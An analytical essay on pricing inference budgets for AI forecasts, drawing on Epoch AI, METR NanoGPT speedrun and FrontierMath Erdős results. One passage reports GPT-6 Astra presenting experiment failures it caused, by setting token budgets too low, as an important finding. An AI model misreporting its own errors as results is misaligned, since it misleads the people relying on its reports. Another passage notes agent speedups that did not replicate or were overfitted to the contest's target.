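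The successes on programs without signs of memorisation are stronger evidence than the failures, because the programs that a model remembers may also be the largest and most difficult. Remembering part of a program could greatly reduce the inference needed to rebuild it, yet not be enough for the model to finish. A more useful test would compare the inference needed to rebuild remembered and unfamiliar programs of similar size and difficulty.

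Comparing programming languages could provide another check on whether models rely on memory. On the leaderboard, models rebuild most programs in both Go, a widely used language, and Ada, which has far less code to learn from. A model that remembers the Go version of a program could copy parts of it when writing in Go, but would have to translate them into Ada. If models relied heavily on memory, the difference in cost between the two languages should be larger for programs they remember than for unfamiliar ones.

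Memory affects what a result is evidence for more than whether the result counts. For someone who wants a copy of gotree, the price is $251 whether or not the AI relied on memory. A forecast of whether AI can build a company's new billing system should assume a larger budget, though perhaps nobody has measured how much larger. AISI's finding that token use grows roughly in line with human time doesn't solve this problem, because it doesn't separate familiar work from new work.

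### When quality may be the limit

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work, where an AI can't use a set of automatic tests to confirm that it has finished. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), published on 17 November, reports that none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. The six included the two models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

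In an earlier round in October, six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace, about as much background information as a new employee would get, and one attempt per task without human help.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. A task is fit to automate only at 100%, and Epoch AI would have rejected all of the work or sent it back for revision. The summary gives no spending limit or cost per task, so it can't show directly whether the models needed more money. But the mistakes it describes look like poor judgment. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch AI's graphics and still produced a chart with far too much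 information. A MirrorCode agent can see which tests its program fails, but Fable had no such feedback on its chart. With ten times the budget, it might have polished the same bad design. More attempts could help if a designer picked out the good ones, but the forecast would then be about AI with a human reviewer.

Fable 5.1 could usually make a basic chart to Epoch AI's standard in one try, so Hong and colleagues removed that task from the test. Epoch AI now partly automates making these charts.

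In another mistake from the October round, GPT-6 Astra set an inference budget too low. It had to run a small experiment on other AI models, and it gave them so few tokens that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. If, for example, 60% of the runs that returned an answer had been correct, counting the rest as wrong would have lowered the score to 47%.

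## NanoGPT and the Erdős problems as work with no fixed human price

The human-cost-equivalent budget assumes a job that someone could hire a person to finish. An engineer could quote a price for rebuilding gotree, even though estimates of the time needed range from two to 17 weeks. Nobody can quote a price for proving a theorem that mathematicians have failed to prove for decades, or for making a program as fast as possible, since it could always be a little faster. Forecasters need another way to set the budget for such work.

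### Pricing a 1% speedup

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants must use eight Nvidia H100 chips and reach a fixed level of accuracy at predicting web text, but they may change the training method freely. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 records cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two.

The human cost depends on how much faster the training has to get. In July 2026 METR proposed comparing humans and AI agents across a range of budgets and reporting where they draw level. It calls this the expenditure horizon:

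expenditure horizon = the largest x for which s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)

Here s_A(x) and s_H(x) are the improvements that an agent and a human, respectively, achieve with x dollars. If the two curves cross once, the agent is the better buy below the horizon and the human above it.

METR estimates that a 1% speedup takes a person about 16 hours, which costs roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. The evidence is thin. Two leading contributors recalled spending 142 hours on six records that gained 9.8% in total, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 read the code changes behind each record and estimate how long they took. These estimates averaged 10 hours per 1%, and METR multiplied them by 1.58, the ratio of the time the two contributors recalled to the model's estimate for the same six records.

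The time per 1% speedup ranged from about 4 hours, for a record that took 5 hours and gained 1.3%, to 53 hours, for one that took 16 hours and gained 0.3%. METR left out the around 500 hours that one contributor spent in a year thinking and chatting about ideas. He set 18 records, so that is about 28 hours for each. Adding 28 hours to each of the six records would raise the human cost of a 1% speedup to about $4,700.

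The price also changed during the contest. Before record 19, a 1% speedup cost only about $200 because contestants could borrow known techniques. The price has been fairly stable since then, but METR doubts that it would stay so over a wider range. Anyone making a forecast for next year therefore has to predict the human price as well as the agent's performance.

### What the agents achieved

METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on record 78, which had a training time of 85.56 seconds. The runs lasted up to five days, and the scaffold prompted the agents to continue if they said they were finished too early. METR had discarded earlier runs that started from record 12 because the models seemed to remember improvements that people had made since then.

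Training times vary by chance, so an agent that tries hundreds of small changes will find some that only look faster. METR reran every claimed improvement at least 40 times. The gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, which left both with a horizon of $0. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The best two were Claude Opus 4.8, with a speedup of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5, with about 1%.

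Some of these gains would be of little use outside the contest. The contest's code maintainer would accept changes that make up about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's, but would reject several others as too closely fitted to the contest's target. Opus 4.8's acceptable changes add up to a speedup of about 0.9%, which a human could achieve for $2,250. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* (2026) notes that METR did not test the newer Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, so current agents may do better.

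METR also calculated the horizons with two other assumptions about the human cost. Dividing each horizon by the assumed cost of 1% gives the speedup at that point.

| Human cost of 1% | Opus 4.8's horizon | Speedup | GPT-5.5's horizon | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.32% | $2,300 | 0.92% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.44% | $9,400 | 0.94% |

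If humans are 2.5 times cheaper than in METR's main estimate, Opus 4.8's horizon shrinks by a factor of 27 and GPT-5.5 moves ahead of it. Cunningham warns in a survey for METR that the horizon is unstable when the agent and human curves have similar slopes, because a small change in either curve can move the crossing point a long way.

If human work costs four times as much, Opus 4.8's horizon more than quadruples, but the speedup rises only from 1.32% to 1.44%. METR argues that the speedup is less sensitive to the human price than the horizon is. The table supports this, but the speedup is stable only at the higher prices and still grows elevenfold between $1,000 and $2,500. The $14,400 figure is also more than METR planned to spend on any run, so it presumably relies on extending the curve.

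If the human price includes the contributor's thinking time, it is $4,700, which falls between the last two rows. The speedup at the crossing point must then be between 1.32% and 1.44%, which puts Opus 4.8's horizon between about $6,200 and $6,800. Counting the time spent chatting about ideas changes the horizon by a factor of two.

### Experiments cost more than tokens

Agents have to train the model to test whether a change speeds up training. They had constant access to 32 H100 chips, and experiments made up roughly 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. A typical $10,000 run therefore included about $1,000 to $3,000 of tokens.

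If a forecast allows $2,500 for inference alone, the total cost of a run could be $8,300 to $25,000. If the $2,500 has to cover everything, as in the human-cost-equivalent budget, only $250 to $750 is left for inference. The first forecast therefore allows 3 to 10 times as much spending as the second, even though the two sound almost the same.

The human contributors spent much less on chips. One paid about $3,000 over 18 records, or $167 per record, while the labour for a typical record cost about $3,550. He and the other contributor usually tried ideas on a single chip. One told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute", and METR left computing out of the human cost.

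METR thinks its agents ran many wasteful experiments because the chips were always available. Cheaper experiments would let an agent reach a given speedup for less, but they wouldn't necessarily raise its horizon much. If Opus 4.8 can't get past 1.5%, its horizon can't exceed $3,750 (1.5 times $2,500), however cheap its experiments become. A forecast of a 1% speedup for under $2,500 might depend on how efficiently the agent uses chips, whereas a forecast of a 3% speedup would depend on whether it can find better ideas.

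### Why a lead at $1,000 can disappear by $10,000

Ten agents that can each beat a human with $1,000 may not together beat a human with $10,000, because they may all find the same improvements. Cunningham (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compares research to picking apples. In this model, agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, like pickers who can reach only the lower branches. Once they have found those, more agents add little, while humans can keep finding improvements.

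The table shows an invented agent whose speedup levels off at 1.5%. Its speedup after spending x dollars is 1.5% × x/(x + 500). The human gains 1% for every $2,500.

| Budget | Agent's speedup | Human's speedup |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0.75% | 0.2% |
| $1,000 | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| $3,250 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| $10,000 | 1.4% | 4.0% |

The agent's expenditure horizon, the largest budget at which it still matches a human working alone, is $3,250. A sensible buyer would stop the agent at about $870, because beyond that another dollar buys more improvement from the human. By then the agent has gained 0.95%, which would have cost $2,380 in human labour, so the buyer has saved about $1,510. METR's survey calls this the expenditure saving, and it measures what the agent is worth to the buyer.

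An agent's results also depend on which version of the program it starts from. If agents have already made the improvements they can find, another agent of the same kind will look worse, even though its abilities haven't changed. Record 78 already included some changes made by AI, which probably shortened the horizons METR measured. A forecast therefore needs to specify the starting version, because the same agent could pass the test from one version and fail it from a later one that includes its improvements.

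In a forum version of his essay *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, Cunningham guesses that agents in March 2026 could do about a month's worth of professional work on an optimisation problem before getting stuck. He calls this a very loose reading of the evidence. A month of 160 hours at $150 an hour comes to $24,000. Opus 4.8's $3,300 on NanoGPT is worth only 22 hours at that rate, so either the guess was too high or NanoGPT is harder for agents than most such problems.

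Earlier tests showed the same pattern of agents leading at first and humans catching up. In METR's *AI R&D Evaluation Report*, which introduced the RE-Bench machine-learning problems, every agent tested beat the human experts at a two-hour budget, but humans gained more from extra time. But agents may not level off on every task. joelbkr recalls that the researchers expected RE-Bench scores to flatten quickly as agents got more compute, but the scores kept rising.

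If agents eventually do better than humans at every budget, the curves never cross and the expenditure horizon has no finite value. For example, an agent that gains 1% for every $500 will always be ahead of a human who needs $2,500 for the same gain, and so will an agent that needs only $50. The horizon can't distinguish between the two agents. METR's survey suggests comparing the cost of a fixed improvement instead. By that measure, the first agent costs one-fifth as much as the human and the second one-fiftieth. A forecaster can avoid the problem by naming the improvement at the start, for instance a 1% speedup from record 78 for a total of $2,500.

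### Problems that no human has solved

Many of the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) remain unsolved. Unlike the speedrun, each has a clear end point, but no one has reached it, so there is no record of how long a solution takes. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that lists 1,217 Erdős problems. In August 2026 he picked 68 that he considered especially interesting and difficult from the 652 that were still open.

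*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes how Epoch AI turned Erdős problems into a benchmark. An AI has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. Software then checks the proof, so the budget doesn't have to cover expert referees. Each AI model gets one attempt per problem and must stop after $300 or 72 hours of working time.

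GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, one for $218 and the other for $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. If each failed attempt cost $300, Astra's 68 attempts would cost about $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution.

Even a simple limit of $300 was hard to enforce. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices at the time, so Epoch AI used Sol's. Astra's prices turned out to be about twice as high, and attempts that seemed to stop at $300 had really cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the costs and removed a third solution from the score because it had cost $405. They acknowledge that the correction is imperfect, because Astra's budget display still showed about $140 available when it had really spent $300, and it might have worked differently if the display had been correct.

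Epoch AI also ran Astra many more times with larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts, it solved five problems.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

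Problem 1 dates from 1931 and concerns sets of whole numbers, such as 1, 2, 4, 8, in which every selection has a different sum. Erdős asked whether the largest number in such a set must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, where n is the size of the set. Astra showed that the largest number can be a smaller and smaller fraction of 2ⁿ as n grows.

For problem 74, the six successes cost $47, $84, $150, $183, $218 and $271. The estimated success rate is therefore 33% at $100, 67% at $200 and 100% at $300, and a 50% success rate requires a budget of $150. Most of the other problems have no such curve. Epoch AI completed 172 attempts at 56 of the 63 problems that Astra never solved, and all 172 failed.

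Cotra claims that the required budget rarely falls near the human cost. That claim can't be tested on these problems because nobody knows the human cost. A required budget of $150 for problem 74 seems tiny compared with a mathematician's salary, but mathematicians had worked on the problem without solving it.

According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. The 14 successful attempts cost only $4,566, about 2% of the total. By counting only the cheapest success on each problem, someone could truthfully report that AI had solved five important open problems for less than $1,600, but nobody could have repeated this for $1,600 without knowing in advance which problems to try and which of Astra's attempts would succeed.

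People have since solved more of the list, with and without AI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, counted 17 solved problems by 29 October. OpenAI had released over 700 mathematical proofs that month, including solutions to many of the 68. These solutions are evidence for a forecast with no spending limit, but they don't show whether Astra or any other model could have found them for $300 each.

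### The success curve for the unit-distance problem

In another problem, from 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if you place n points on a flat surface. He conjectured that the number can't grow much faster than n. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. The model was not built specifically for mathematics, and OpenAI had been testing it on a collection of Erdős problems.

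OpenAI then ran its models on the problem with different amounts of compute and plotted how often they succeeded at each amount. Forecasters seldom have this kind of data for a real research problem.

But OpenAI chose this problem for the curve after a model had solved it. The curve therefore shows how much compute it takes to solve the problem again, not how much it takes to find a problem that AI can solve. Suppose each attempt costs $1,000 and has a 50% chance of solving the problem. A solution then costs $2,000 on average. If the problem is one of 50 and the model can't solve the other 49, trying each one once costs $50,000 and has a 50% chance of producing a solution. Someone who didn't know which problem was solvable would spend $100,000 on average if they repeated the whole set until they got a solution.

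OpenAI's $2,000 figure for the mathematics results it announced in August also covers only the successes. In the announcement, as Zvi quotes it, OpenAI priced the tokens needed to find the solutions at Sol's rates, although an internal version of Astra had found them. At Astra's later prices, the same tokens would cost about $4,000, still without counting any failures.

The cost also depends on what counts as a proof. OpenAI's model wrote an 18-page proof of the unit-distance result in ordinary mathematical language. Epoch AI reports that a later version in Lean took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because it had to prove a known theorem that Lean's library lacked. At an assumed ten tokens a line and $30 per million tokens, just writing those lines once would cost $360. An AI could find the right argument but reach FrontierMath Erdős's $300 limit before finishing the formal proof. The benchmark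 may therefore underestimate how many of the problems AI could solve for a mathematician willing to read an ordinary proof.

### Substitutes for a human price

If a task has no fixed human price, a forecaster could limit the inference budget to a fixed sum, the value of the result, or what people have already spent on the problem, or could set no limit.

A fixed sum is the easiest limit to apply, because a judge can check whether an attempt cost less than $300 without deciding what the work is worth. But the number is arbitrary, and raising it from $300 to $410 would have added problem 1 to Astra's official score.

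A buyer cares about the value of the result. For a company that spends $100 million on training a model, a 1% saving is worth $1 million, which is 400 times the $2,500 that METR estimates as the human cost of a 1% speedup on NanoGPT. The company could reasonably spend far more than $2,500 on an agent if the improvement carried over to its own, much larger model. It may not carry over, although Muon, a training method invented for the speedrun, has become widely used.

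A theorem is harder to value. Erdős offered cash prizes for some of his problems, in amounts that reflected how important or difficult he thought each one was. But many of the 68 have no prize, so an AI whose budget was set by the prize would have nothing to spend on them. A judge would have to ask what a university or foundation would pay, and the answers could easily differ by a factor of ten.

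Past human effort on a famous problem can be enormous. OpenAI quotes the mathematician Noga Alon as saying that everyone in combinatorial geometry had thought about the unit-distance problem. If 500 people each spent 40 hours on it at $50 an hour, that would be $1 million. But this is the cost of failed attempts, not of a solution. Basing the AI's budget on past effort also gives the most money to the problems that have attracted the most attention. Bloom notes that many of the Erdős problems AI had solved earlier were obscure and needed only small changes to known methods. If people had spent ten hours on one of those, the AI's budget would be $500, even if a solution were worth much more.

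Allowing any budget avoids these estimates but makes it almost impossible to show that AI can't do something. After 172 failed attempts, someone can still argue that the next might work with ten times the money. In practice, a judge would have to count only solutions found by the deadline, so the forecast would partly be about how much companies choose to spend.

The choice would have changed the verdict on a forecast that AI would solve at least five of the 68 problems by 1 September 2026. The table assumes that each value-based budget covers all the attempts needed to find five solutions, and that past effort averages $1 million per problem.

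| Budget rule | Total allowed | Did AI solve five? |
|---|---|---|
| $300 per problem, one attempt each | $20,400 | No, it solved two |
| Value of $20,000 per solution | $100,000 | Probably not |
| Value of $50,000 per solution | $250,000 | Yes |
| Past human effort | $68 million | Yes |
| Any budget | No limit | Yes |

The $20,000 value is what a mathematician would earn for 400 hours at $50 an hour. With $100,000, Astra could make two attempts at every problem, with a limit of $650 per attempt. In Epoch AI's runs, one in four attempts at problem 1 succeeded for less than that, as did one in three at each of problems 548 and 571. If those are the true success rates, two attempts at each problem would have about a 14% chance of solving all three. The rates come from few attempts, so the real chance could be quite different, but the verdict would probably still be "no".

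If the forecast had required ten solutions, the first row would still be a clear "no". The last two rows would have been much harder to judge, because nobody had reported spending anything close to $68 million on the list by 1 September. Epoch AI's $220,000 produced five solutions, but we can't infer from that what 300 times as much would have produced.

For these problems, a fixed sum seems best for a public forecast because everyone can check it, while a buyer should use the value of the result. Past effort is the weakest of the four options because it measures a problem's past popularity more than what a solution should cost.

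### How many problems the AI may try

A limit of $300 per problem is still ambiguous if the forecast doesn't say how many problems the AI may try. Astra solved problem 74 for less than $300 in every attempt, but it solved only 3% of the list on that budget. The claim "AI can solve an important open problem for $300" is therefore true of problem 74 but very unlikely to be true of a problem picked at random.

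If Astra had a 2-in-68 chance on each problem in a new list of similar difficulty, and the results were independent, its chance of solving at least one would depend on the length of the list:

| Problems tried | Chance of at least one solution | Maximum total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | $300 |
| 10 | 26% | $3,000 |
| 68 | 87% | $20,400 |
| 200 | 99.7% | $60,000 |

Every row has the same model and the same budget per problem. A company that tries 200 problems and announces one success can truthfully say that the solution cost less than $300, and so can a company that tries one problem and gets lucky. Only the first company's success was predictable, and its 200 attempts could have cost up to $60,000 in total.

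The limit can also apply to the whole list. With a total of $300 for 68 problems, Astra would have $4.41 for each, less than a tenth of what its cheapest solution cost. It could spend all $300 on one problem, but it would have to choose the right one. If a mathematician chooses for it, forecasters should disclose this, because a good choice could help more than the extra $20,100 that a limit of $300 per problem would allow.
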